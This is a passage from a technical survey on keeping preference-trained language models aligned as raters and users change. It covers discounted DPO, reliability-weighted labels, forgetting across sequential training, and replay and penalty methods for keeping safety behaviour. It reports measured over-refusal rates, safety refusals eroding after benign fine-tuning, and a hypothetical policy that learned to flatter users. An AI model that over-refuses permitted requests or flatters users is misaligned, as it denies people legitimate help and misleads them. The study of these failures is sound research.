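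Much of the uncertainty comes from having only one control per person. Repeat ratings of the control had a reliability of 0.586, where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points before the change clearly exceeded measurement noise. If the errors were independent, four controls per person would have narrowed the interval by more than a third. Zhang and colleagues used only one because the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

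They also tested whether participants had changed how much importance they gave to eight qualities, such as originality and clarity, and found no significant change. Such a change would matter more for preference training than a general rise in ratings, which would cancel out in comparisons. But with 63 participants, the test could easily have missed a moderate change.

### Errors and changes of mind

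Measuring drift precisely on anchor items does not show whether the new judgement is worse. Raters who choose the thorough answer less often may be too tired to read it, or they may have learned from experience that long answers contain more unsupported claims. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate real changes in criteria from effects of the survey by asking participants in each wave how much each quality mattered to them. A score based on these answers tracked the ratings closely but did not explain the change between waves.

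Developers can settle some cases with adjudicated answers. If experts have established which of two algebra solutions is correct and raters increasingly choose the other, the raters are making more mistakes. Experts cannot establish in the same way that a warm answer is better than a brief one, so for such pairs developers need judgements from a sample of the people the model serves, on the same anchors in both periods.

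| Raters' judgements | Users' judgements | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Changed | Unchanged | Rater drift |
| Changed | Changed in the same way | Preference shift |
| Unchanged | Changed | Preference shift that the labels miss |

Developers have to collect the first user sample before they suspect a problem, and it needs to be about as large as the sample of raters' judgements. The second user sample should include people who have stopped using the product. Developers can also show raters their old and new judgements together, without the dates, and ask which they stand by and why. If a rater points to an unsupported claim, someone can check that reason.

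These checks still leave a value judgement to make. Users' immediate reactions may really have changed, but the GPT-4o episode showed that a response people like at once may not serve them well.

### Discounting older comparisons

A developer who knows that preferences have changed can give old comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, do this with non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO). If comparison $i$ comes from period $t_i$ and the current period is $T$, the loss is

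$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \sum_i \gamma^{\,T-1-t_i}\,\ell_i(\pi),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary DPO loss on that comparison.

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Comparisons from the latest complete period have a weight of 1, and each earlier period has $\gamma$ times the weight of the period after it. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO.

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and equal numbers of comparisons in each period, the weights over a long history add up to

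$$1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.95} = 20,$$

so the total weight is that of 20 undiscounted periods. The half-life is $\log 0.5/\log 0.95 \approx 13.5$ periods. What this means in practice depends on the length of a period. Twenty periods last 20 months if the developer retrains monthly, but only about four days if retraining takes place every five hours.

#### The theoretical bound

Son and colleagues bound the trained policy's regret under current preferences. For the same kind of policy as in Xu and colleagues' proofs, with $d$ fixed features, the bound is of order

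$$d\,\sqrt{B}\;n^{-1/4},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $B$ limits the total distance that the best policy's parameters move over the whole history. If $B$ stays the same, the bound falls as slowly as Xu and colleagues' bounds for robust DPO. If preferences keep moving at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to the length of the history, and so does $n$. The bound then rises as the data accumulate, so it is useful only if the change slows down or stops.

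The proof uses the discount $\gamma = 1-\sqrt{B/(dT)}$. With eight features ($d$), 100 periods ($T$) and a total movement of 2 ($B$), this gives 0.95. Developers do not know $B$ in practice, but the discount may not need to be exact. In a simulation with eight features, preferences stayed fixed for 33 periods, changed gradually for 33 and then stayed fixed again. NS-DPO ranked over 80% of test pairs correctly at every discount from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did much worse. Discarding all feedback from before a cut-off also worked, but only if the cut-off excluded the period of change. A very short window slowed training.

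#### Experiments with and without drift

The language-model tests used a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 100 simulated periods. In one experiment, the preferred answers to questions about global issues moved gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for methods that weight all periods equally. Adding the period number to the prompt did not help ordinary DPO much.

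In another experiment, the labels switched abruptly from one reward model's preferences to another's. NS-DPO stayed above 50% accuracy even when the switch came at period 81 and reversed every label, because the 20% of comparisons that came after the switch carried about 65% of the total weight at a discount of 0.95. Ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. When no labels changed, the two methods performed equally well.

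A third experiment changed the labels from a reward for helpfulness to a reward for safety. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO led by more than ten points. When it was sudden, the lead was largest if the change came late and reversed most of the labels. However, Son and colleagues set the discount in this experiment with a formula that includes the true date of the change, so a developer who did not know the date could not tune the discount this way. The formula gives 0.91 for a change at period 51 and 0.76 for one at period 81.

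#### Faster adaptation to the wrong labels

In all these experiments, the newest labels define the right answer, so none tests rater drift. Suppose raters' judgements are stable for 100 periods, and then the accurate response's win rate against the warmer one falls from 73% to 45%. With equal weights, a model trained on all the comparisons would keep favouring the accurate response for about another 460 periods. With a discount of 0.95 per period, it would switch to the warmer one after about 34.

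If users now prefer warmth, discounting spares them more than 400 periods of answers they do not want. If only the raters have changed, it makes the model go wrong more than 400 periods earlier. A safer rule would be to lower $\gamma$ only after users' judgements on the anchor items have moved in the same direction as the raters'.

### Weighting labels by rater reliability

Developers can also weight labels by who gave them. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) introduces reliability-guided preference optimisation (RGPO) for datasets in which several raters judge each pair. The method infers the probable true preference for each pair from the labels, giving more weight to reliable raters, then re-estimates each rater's reliability from how often their labels match the inferred preferences. It repeats these steps until the estimates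 settle.

RGPO removes pairs that come out as ties from the training set. This removed 29% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset with 227 raters, compared with 12% under a simple vote. RGPO then multiplies each remaining pair's DPO loss by a weight that rises with agreement among the raters, counting reliable raters for more. With five equally reliable raters and the standard scaling, the weight is 0.88 for a unanimous pair and 0.51 for a pair with a three-to-two vote.

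The table shows win rates with and without RGPO on the two chat benchmarks from the Mutual-Taught experiments. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates are adjusted for length. SimPO is a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference model. HelpSteer2 is a second dataset of human helpfulness judgements.

| Dataset and model | Method | AlpacaEval 2, without | AlpacaEval 2, with | Arena-Hard, without | Arena-Hard, with |
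|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama 8B | DPO | 35.55% | 38.30% | 43.7% | 46.6% |
| MultiPref, Llama 8B | SimPO | 60.45% | 63.29% | 36.1% | 37.6% |
| MultiPref, Qwen 7B | DPO | 50.82% | 51.95% | 78.2% | 77.1% |
| MultiPref, Qwen 7B | SimPO | 73.09% | 80.05% | 82.8% | 85.2% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | DPO | 28.78% | 31.82% | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 8B | SimPO | 28.62% | 40.32% | 6.1% | 26.1% |

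The gains for DPO are small, and one result is slightly worse. The largest gain, for SimPO on HelpSteer2, is partly a recovery from failed training. The Llama model scored 36.9% on Arena-Hard before this training, so even with RGPO it ended up worse than it started.

Most of the benefit for DPO seems to come from inferring the preferences. On MultiPref, the Llama model scored 37.48% on AlpacaEval 2 when Huang and colleagues removed the agreement weights, and 35.77% when they kept the weights but removed the reliability estimates. Dropping the pairs that raters said they were least confident about gave 36.08%. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so the method treated each label's position in the list as if it were a person, which makes the results on that dataset weaker evidence about the reliability of individuals.

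RGPO can reduce the influence of a rater who becomes careless when the others do not. But it gives each rater one score for the whole dataset, so someone who was accurate for months and then lapsed may keep a good score for a long time. Estimating reliability separately for each period would help, but it would leave fewer labels for each estimate, and some of the lowest scores in MultiPref already belonged to raters with too few labels for a stable estimate.

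Shared drift is harder to detect because RGPO measures reliability by agreement. If four of five raters come to prefer warmth over accuracy, RGPO infers that the warmer response is better and lowers its reliability estimate for the one rater who has not changed. It then treats the pair as less contested than the vote suggests and gives it more weight in training. It also lowers its estimates for minority groups with different preferences, such as the delivery drivers who want short replies. Developers could instead score reliability on adjudicated anchors, which would lower the scores of all the raters who drifted, but this works only for questions whose answers experts can establish.

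## Keeping earlier behaviour while learning new preferences

Training on old and new comparisons can change behaviour that none of the comparisons covers, however developers weight them. A language model uses the same parameters for every kind of prompt, but the loss depends only on the prompts and responses in the training data. Training therefore changes a parameter when doing so lowers the loss, even if behaviour outside the training data also depends on that parameter.

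A model with two parameters, $a$ and $b$, illustrates the problem. Suppose its score for rhyming in a poem is $a+b$, its score for answering an email briefly is $-b$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability. With $a=b=1$, the model rhymes 88% of the time and answers emails briefly 27% of the time. The developer then trains it on emails until it answers briefly 73% of the time, which requires a score of 1. Training lowers $b$ to $-1$, so the rhyming score falls to 0 and the model rhymes only half the time. Raising $a$ to 3 would have kept the rhyming rate at 88%, but $a$ has no effect on the email score, so the gradient of the email loss with respect to $a$ is zero and training leaves $a$ at 1.

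Meta had a similar problem in 2023 with the chat version of Llama 2. Each round fine-tuned the model on the best responses sampled from the previous round's model. Touvron and colleagues report in *Llama 2* that the third version was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming lines. The team then added the best samples from all earlier rounds to the training data. They say this fixed the problem but give no figures.

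### Two preference objectives in a row

Later preference training does not always erase earlier preferences. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, used DPO to train an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on one objective and then another, in both orders, using four datasets. They used LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 1% of the total in this case. The table shows the share of held-out pairs on which the trained model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no net change.

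| Dataset | First objective, then second | First objective, after stage 1 | First objective, after stage 2 | Second objective, after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Harmless, helpful | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
| Anthropic | Helpful, harmless | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
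| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, helpful | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, harmless | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

On Anthropic's data, harmlessness training removed about two-thirds of the earlier gain in helpfulness, while helpfulness training removed about a third of the earlier gain in harmlessness. On UltraFeedback, the second stage of training improved performance on the first objective. The two UltraFeedback objectives, instruction-following and honesty, are nearly the same in practice, since training on instruction-following alone had already raised the honesty score to 84.3%.

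PKU-SafeRLHF shows how an average can hide forgetting. After harmlessness training, the average reward margin on helpfulness pairs rose from 0.62 to 1.23 because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others. The share of pairs above the original model's level fell by ten percentage points.

Bhandari and colleagues doubt that conflict between the objectives causes the forgetting, because the two objectives' gradients were almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between them ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition. This is weak evidence, because two random directions would have a cosine of around 0.0001 with 84 million trainable parameters, and noise in small batches biases measured cosines towards zero. Slightly harmful updates can also add up over the 281 steps of a training stage. On Anthropic's data, training on either objective alone pushed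 the other below 50%, to 38.1% and 41.1%, which looks like a real conflict. Bhandari and colleagues call the gradient evidence suggestive, and they used one model and one random seed.

### Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning

Later training can undo safety behaviour even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) fine-tuned chat versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code completion, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. After each task, they sent the model 240 harmful requests and used a classifier to measure how often it gave a harmful response.

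This harmful-compliance rate rose in every order, on average from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. The order made a large difference. Llama's rate after the science questions was 10.4% when they came first, but averaged 47.7% when they came last. A developer who tested each new task only on the original model would have badly underestimated the damage.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared ways to prevent this loss. They trained a Llama 2 model on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous. Then they fine-tuned it on maths or coding problems. The last two columns show the share of new problems the model solved.

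| Remedy | Harmful compliance after maths | Harmful compliance after coding | Maths score | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 46.4% | 24.8% | 20.7% |
| Replay with stored logits (DER) | 0.5% | 0.5% | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection (A-GEM) | 0.9% | 0.4% | 22.6% | 20.7% |
| Matching internal states (LwF) | 2.7% | 4.3% | 20.4% | 18.9% |
| Penalty on important parameters (EWC) | 44.8% | 8.7% | 23.8% | 8.5% |
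| Merging weights (MagMax) | 16.0% | 9.3% | 22.8% | 14.6% |

Both studies fine-tuned models on example answers instead of comparisons. Preference updates also change shared parameters, so they can cause the same kind of loss of earlier behaviour, but the size of the loss may differ.

### Replay

Replay mixes stored older data into the new training set. In the two-parameter model, if a few poems were added to the emails, training would raise $a$ while lowering $b$, so the model could learn to reply briefly and keep rhyming.

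There are two ways to learn from a stored example. The model can learn to reproduce the stored response, or it can learn to match the logits of an earlier model, which are the raw scores that model gave to each possible next token. Dark Experience Replay (DER) uses the logits. With $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ for the loss on new data, $x$ and $y$ for a stored prompt and response, and $z$ for the stored logits, a combined loss is

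$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + c_1\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + c_2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|f_\theta(x)-z\|^2\big],$$

where $f_\theta(x)$ are the current model's logits at the same positions in the response. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado switched the two added terms on and off separately. They mixed 500 stored examples into the 5,000 for each new task: 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers. The table gives averages over three task orders. Over-refusal is the share of harmless but dangerous-looking requests that the model refused, on a deliberately difficult test.

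| Training | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Stored responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Stored logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching logits kept both models close to their original behaviour. Training on the stored responses changed Mistral far more, making it refuse nearly every harmful request and two-thirds of the harmless ones. This is in effect new safety training, since it goes well beyond what the original model had learned. Using both terms gave results in between for Mistral, and brought harmful compliance below the original level in all six task orders, with averages of 7.4% for Mistral and 1.1% for Llama.

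The mix of stored examples also matters. In two of the orders, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave Mistral equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples instead of a 70–30 split. Over-refusal fell by 11 points in one order and 15 in the other, while harmful compliance rose by 5.5 and 1.2 points respectively.

Replay raised the number of training updates by about a tenth and left scores on the new tasks nearly unchanged. Storing logits takes more space than storing text, because each position needs one number for every vocabulary entry. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 200-token response needs about 26 million numbers. But a small store may be enough. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on maths data, a tenth of which was harmful, DER held harmful compliance to 2.3% with 250 stored examples and 3.5% with 50.

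Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) uses stored examples in another way. It computes the gradient $g_{\text{old}}$ on them at each step and compares it with the gradient $g$ on the new data. If their inner product is negative, the update would raise the old loss, so the program removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{old}}}{\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2}\,g_{\text{old}}.$$

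In the two-parameter model, the email data would lower $b$ by 1 and leave $a$ unchanged without projection. The projected update lowers $b$ by 0.5 and raises $a$ by 0.5, so the rhyming score stays the same while the email score improves half as fast. A-GEM did almost as well as DER on clean data. But when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, A-GEM's harmful-compliance rate reached 16.6%, possibly because the old and new gradients then conflicted at too many steps.

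### Penalties for moving away

Developers can also penalise distance from an earlier model. How much this preserves depends on whether the earlier model stays fixed. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ has an old value $\theta_{\text{old}}$, which serves as the anchor, and the new data are best fitted at $\theta_{\text{new}}$. Training minimises

$$(\theta-\theta_{\text{new}})^2 + \lambda(\theta-\theta_{\text{old}})^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta = \frac{\theta_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}}}{1+\lambda}.$$

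The parameter stops $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the way back from the new optimum to the anchor. With $\lambda=1$, an anchor at the old value of 0 and a new optimum of 8, it stops at 4, halfway between the two. If the developer repeats the update with the same anchor, the parameter stays at 4.

If the developer resets the anchor to the latest model after each update, the parameter goes to 4, then 6, then 7. After three updates towards the same optimum, the old position has only one eighth of the weight. Keeping that weight at one half would require a $\lambda$ of about 3.8 for three updates and about 75 for 52 weekly updates. A penalty that seems strong in any one update can therefore preserve almost none of the old position over a year.

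The KL penalty in preference training has the same weakness. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the developer makes the latest policy the new reference and trains on the same reward again, the factors multiply to $e^{3r/\beta}$ after three rounds, the same as one round with a third of the penalty. For two replies that start out equally likely and differ by one point of reward, with $\beta=1$, the better one's probability is 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three, whereas it would stay at 73% with a fixed reference model.

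Moving the reference is still useful when the new reward is right, and it accounted for much of the improvement in Ackermann and colleagues' experiments. Developers therefore need a way to hold some behaviour fixed while letting the rest change more freely, which a single penalty on the whole model cannot provide.

#### Where the penalty applies

The usual KL penalty averages over the prompts in the new data, so it restrains behaviour on other prompts only indirectly. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested a KL penalty towards the original model while fine-tuning on general instructions, maths, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. The penalty lowered the average rate of harmful compliance across the stages only from 36.7% to 33.5% on a Qwen2.5 model and from 44.2% to 43.6% on a Llama model, and the rate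 rose slightly on Qwen3. Matching logits on stored safety prompts worked much better in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, although it used different models and tasks.

A penalty on new data can sometimes be enough. Learning without Forgetting (LwF), as Alssum and colleagues adapted it, adds the squared difference between the current and earlier models' last hidden states, the internal numbers from which a model calculates its next-token scores:

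$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + c\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new}}\big[\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{old}}(x)\|^2\big].$$

LwF needs no stored data, but it takes an extra pass through the earlier model for each example. After maths training, it kept harmful compliance to 2.7%. When a tenth of the training data was harmful, it also refused fewer harmless requests than DER, 3.0% against 14.4%. But when a fifth of the data was harmful, LwF's harmful compliance rose to 55.6%, while DER's was 3.5%. LwF had no stored safety examples to counteract the harmful ones in the user's data.

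#### Penalties on important parameters

Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC) gives each parameter its own penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2.$$

The Fisher information $F_i$ estimates how strongly the old behaviour depends on parameter $i$. The developer has to store $F_i$ and the old value for every parameter, but doesn't need to keep the old examples after computing $F_i$.

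In the two-parameter model, EWC cannot reach the solution that changes both parameters and preserves their sum, because it penalises changes to each one separately. Rhyming depends equally on $a$ and $b$, so both get the same penalty. EWC limits the change in $b$ and leaves $a$ at 1. If the loss is the squared distance from the target email score and the penalty has equal weight, $b$ stops at 0. The model then rhymes 73% of the time and answers emails briefly 50% of the time, so it has lost some of the old behaviour and learned only part of the new one.

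The measured results show a similar compromise. In Alssum and colleagues' experiments, EWC left harmful compliance at 44.8% after maths training, and it cut the coding score by more than half. Bach and colleagues found that EWC cut harmful compliance by more than half on Qwen2.5, to 17.4%, but only from 44.2% to 40.2% on Llama.

### Fixed targets for old preferences

Ordinary DPO never stops widening the reward gap, so replaying the same few comparisons in every round can make a model extremely confident about them without preserving the preference more generally.

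Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *COPR*, give each comparison a fixed target instead. Their method, continual optimal policy regularisation, starts from a set of $J$ ranked responses to a prompt, with $j=1$ for the worst and $j=J$ for the best. It calculates how a well-trained policy should divide its probability among them:

$$P_t^*(y_j) = \frac{\pi_{t-1}(y_j\mid x)\,e^{A_j/\beta}}{\sum_k \pi_{t-1}(y_k\mid x)\,e^{A_k/\beta}}, \qquad A_j = \frac{2j-J-1}{J}.$$

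Here $\pi_{t-1}$ is the policy from the previous round. For two responses, $A_j$ is −0.5 for the worse one and 0.5 for the better one. If the previous policy gave both the same probability and $\beta=1$, the target probability of the better one is 73%. Once the model reaches this target, the loss no longer widens the gap between them.

In later rounds, COPR keeps the old targets for a small sample of stored prompts. A later version of the paper, *COPR* (2024), treats these targets as constraints. Training may not move the policy further from them than it was when the round began, and the weight on a constraint grows while the policy violates it. The targets stay fixed, but the limit is reset each round, so if the policy ends one round slightly over the limit, the next round allows that larger distance. This is a milder form of the moving-anchor problem.

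The later version trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on question answering, summaries and positive film reviews in turn, storing 5% of the old data. Automatic scorers rated each task from 0 to 1. Forgetting is the average drop in score on earlier tasks, measured from each task's previous best.

| Method | Final average score | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| COPR | 0.774 | 0.029 |
| DPO with replay | 0.758 | 0.024 |
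| COPR, plain replay instead of constraints | 0.755 | 0.031 |
| COPR, no constraints | 0.700 | 0.054 |
| COPR, 1% of old data | 0.764 | 0.041 |
| COPR, 10% of old data | 0.784 | 0.019 |

COPR ended with a better average than DPO with replay but forgot slightly more. It may have learned each task better and so had more to forget. Preference training on all the old and new data averaged 0.786, which COPR nearly matched without retraining on everything. However, none of the three tasks reverses the preferences of another. If raters first preferred long answers to a prompt and later short ones, the old and new targets would conflict, and COPR includes no method for determining which is out of date.

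CPPO, a method from several of the same researchers, changes PPO instead of DPO. It gives each sampled response one weight for following the reward and another for staying close to the previous policy. Responses that are both probable and highly rewarded get a large weight for staying close, on the assumption that they reflect behaviour worth keeping. The method therefore depends on the reward model. If the previous policy had learned to flatter users and the reward model overrated flattery, CPPO would preserve the flattery.

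### Averaging weights

Developers can also repair a model after training by averaging its weights with those of an earlier one:

$$\theta = (1-w)\,\theta_{\text{old}} + w\,\theta_{\text{new}}.$$

Averaging needs no further training, and developers can test several values of $w$ before choosing one. In the one-parameter example, $w=1/(1+\lambda)$ gives the same result as a fixed anchor. In the two-parameter model, averaging has the same limitation as EWC. Averaging the models from before and after email training with $w=0.5$ gives $a=1$ and $b=0$, so the model again keeps only some of its rhymes and learns only part of the new behaviour.

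Alssum and colleagues tested MagMax, which selects weights instead of averaging them. For each parameter, it takes the largest total change from the pretrained model recorded after any training stage and multiplies it by a scaling factor. If safety training moves a parameter from 0 to 0.5 and maths training brings it back to 0.2, MagMax keeps the 0.5, before scaling. It lowered harmful compliance after maths training from 66.0% to 16.0%, but was worse than every method that used stored examples, and it cut the coding score from 20.7% to 14.6%. A large change is not always important, and parameters from different stages may not work well together.

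### Filtering the new data

Bach and colleagues leave out the training examples that seem most likely to cause forgetting. From each batch, they first drop examples whose loss is more than one standard deviation from the mean. Of the remaining examples, they keep those whose gradient size is closest to the median, so that a fifth of the original batch is left. The table gives harmful compliance averaged over four successive tasks.

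| Training examples | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| Random sample | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
| Moderate gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |
| Smallest gradients | 8.4% | 13.3% | 3.0% |

Training on fewer examples explains part of the improvement, since a random sample also helps. The rest seems to come from avoiding examples with large gradients. Average task performance stayed about the same on Llama and improved on both Qwen models. Choosing examples with the smallest gradients preserved safety better than choosing those with moderate gradients, but lowered task performance by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Measuring the gradients increased computation by 51%.

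Bach and colleagues found that large gradients often came from tasks with very short answers, which differ sharply from the model's usual style. Short answers cannot be the whole explanation, because in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, training on classifying film reviews as positive or negative raised harmful compliance to only 6.2%, while training on multi-step maths problems raised it to 66.0%.

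The filter may also be a poor fit for preference shift. With DPO, a comparison usually produces a large gradient when the model ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the rater. If users have started to prefer brief replies, the comparisons that show this are among those the filter would remove. The filter could protect the model from incorrect new data, but it would also delay learning the new preference.

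### Training on the policy's own responses

Shenfeld and colleagues argue in *RL's Razor* (2025) that a model may forget less if it learns from responses it wrote itself. They found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a model's earlier ability than supervised fine-tuning that did equally well on the new task. Forgetting was closely related to the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and original models on the new task's prompts.

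An example shows why the two methods can end up at different distances from the original model. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time and a wrong answer otherwise. If it samples its own answers and trains on the correct ones, it ends up giving A 75% and B 25% of the time. If a developer instead trains it on examples that all use B, it ends up giving only B. Both resulting models are always correct, but the KL divergence from the original model is $\log 2.5 \approx 0.92$ for the first and $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ for the second.

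This may not solve the problem for preference training. Divergence measured on new prompts does not directly measure how behaviour changes on old ones. In Bach and colleagues' experiments, training on examples with large gradients left the model further from the original and less safe than training on those with moderate gradients, which is consistent with a link between divergence and forgetting. But their explicit KL penalty hardly helped, so limiting divergence may not prevent forgetting even if the two are linked.

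Preference training also has no point at which every answer is correct, so a policy can keep raising its reward by moving further from its starting point. Wolf and colleagues' policy trained on its own responses in every round, but it still did badly when each round started from the previous round's model. Finally, a model can learn little from its own samples if it almost never writes the kind of response users now want.

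### Choosing what to preserve

Any method that keeps a model close to its earlier behaviour also keeps its earlier mistakes. With stored logits, Mistral still complied with 46.7% of harmful requests because the original model had complied with 52.1%, and Llama still refused three-quarters of the harmless requests in the difficult test. Forgetting during ordinary fine-tuning had cut Llama's over-refusal from 72.4% to 11.1%, but it had also made Llama comply with far more harmful requests.

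The stored logits in that experiment came only from prompts that the original models had handled correctly, so choosing good examples was not enough to correct behaviour on other prompts. To fix an old fault, developers have to train on better responses, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did with the stored refusals, but this may create a new fault.

Developers who replay preference data need to decide which old comparisons still describe what the model should do. Suppose the office assistant now serves delivery drivers. Replaying old comparisons about factual accuracy would help preserve accuracy, which both groups want, but replaying those between long and short answers would teach the model to ignore the drivers' preferences. If the old labels came from a period of rater drift, replay would also preserve the drift. Before storing a comparison, a developer can ask current users or experts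 to judge it again.

Each protected behaviour then needs its own test, on prompts that are not in the replay data, because scores on the new tasks can miss changes in that behaviour. With both kinds of replay, Mistral did about as well on code, summaries and science questions as it did without replay, but its over-refusal averaged 61.5% over the six orders, compared with 13.0% originally.

Measurements inside the model can also be misleading. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked the "refusal direction", the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts. On Mistral, training on stored logits kept this direction almost unchanged (cosine of 0.976 to the original), yet the model complied with nearly half of the harmful requests. Training on stored responses changed the direction more (cosine of 0.718), but the model complied with only 1.0% of harmful requests.

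## Using robust objectives within repeated updates

Replay and penalties protect earlier behaviour during an update, but between updates the model stays the same while its users change. Training with a robust objective can protect against that change. At each update, the developer collects new comparisons and recentres the ambiguity set on them, so it contains distributions near the new comparisons instead of last year's.

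### How long a radius lasts

Suppose the data distribution moves by at most 0.03 in total variation each month. Total variation obeys the triangle inequality, so after $k$ months the data are at most $0.03k$ from the training distribution. This bound is 0.18 after six months and 0.21 after seven, so a radius of 0.2 covers at least six months. It lasts longer if some of the movements cancel, for example if schoolwork disappears in summer and returns in autumn.

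The six months start when the developer collects the data. If labelling, training and testing take two months, the model is covered for only four months after release.

The monthly rate is an assumption. Developers can estimate it by comparing the shares of broad topics in their logs from month to month, but future shifts can be larger than past ones. If the earlier rise in schoolwork from 20% to 50% of prompts, a distance of 0.30, happened in a single month, the data would fall outside the set at once. Topic shares also don't measure changes in preferences.

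The same arithmetic fails for KL divergence, which does not satisfy the triangle inequality. If schoolwork rises from 20% to 35% and then to 50%, the two steps have divergences of 0.06 and 0.05, but the whole change has a divergence of 0.22, twice their sum. For small equal steps in one direction, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At a monthly KL divergence of 0.005, a radius of 0.2 would therefore last about six months instead of 40.

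Updating more often allows a smaller radius. If the distribution shifts by 0.03 a month, a developer who updates twice a year needs a radius of at least 0.18, while one who updates monthly needs only 0.03. A wide radius can reduce accuracy, as in the Gemma reward models that lost eleven points at 0.4. But monthly updates need new labels every month, and rater drift can enter the model with each batch.

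### Which data to recentre on

The arithmetic so far assumes that all the training data come from the latest month. Adding older comparisons reduces sampling error but moves the centre of the set away from current use. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (Keehan, Anderson and Wiesemann, 2025) analyses this trade-off for Wasserstein sets. If the data from $j$ months ago have weight $w_j$ and the distribution moves by at most $\rho$ a month, then, ignoring sampling error, the centre of the set is at most $\rho\sum_j w_j\,j$ from next month's distribution. The paper measures the amount of data by the effective sample size, $1/\sum_j w_j^2$, the number of equally weighted samples that would give about the same variance.

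The first bound also holds for total variation. The table applies this bound to a radius of 0.2 and a drift of 0.03 a month, with equal numbers of comparisons from each month.

| Training data | Greatest distance from next month | Months covered | Effective months of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest month only | 0.03 | 6 | 1 |
| Last six months, weights 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.08 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Last twelve months, equal weights | 0.195 | 1 | 12 |

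The middle row has one month less cover but almost five times as much data. Its weights are triangular, falling linearly to zero, and Keehan and colleagues prove that this shape is optimal for their bound when the drift is steady and the Wasserstein distance is of order one. An exponential discount with the same average age would give 4.3 effective months. In Keehan and colleagues' tests on stocking several products, triangular weights also did better than a fixed time window or exponential discounting, which NS-DPO uses.

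The radius has to cover sampling error as well as drift, so it protects for less time than the table indicates. For data with $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is more than two, the bound on sampling error shrinks only as $n^{-1/m}$. With ten dimensions, halving the bound would take about a thousand times as much data, and text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions or more. Keehan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the radius and the assumed drift by how well the resulting decisions perform, rather than by the guarantee.

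### Users who disappear from the data

Recentring has a weakness of its own: the new data come only from people who still use the product. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, introduced robust training as a remedy for this feedback loop. In their model, the developer retrains in every round on data from current users, who belong to groups that the developer cannot see. The size of group $k$ changes according to

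$$N_k(t+1) = N_k(t)\,\nu\big(R_k(t)\big) + b_k.$$

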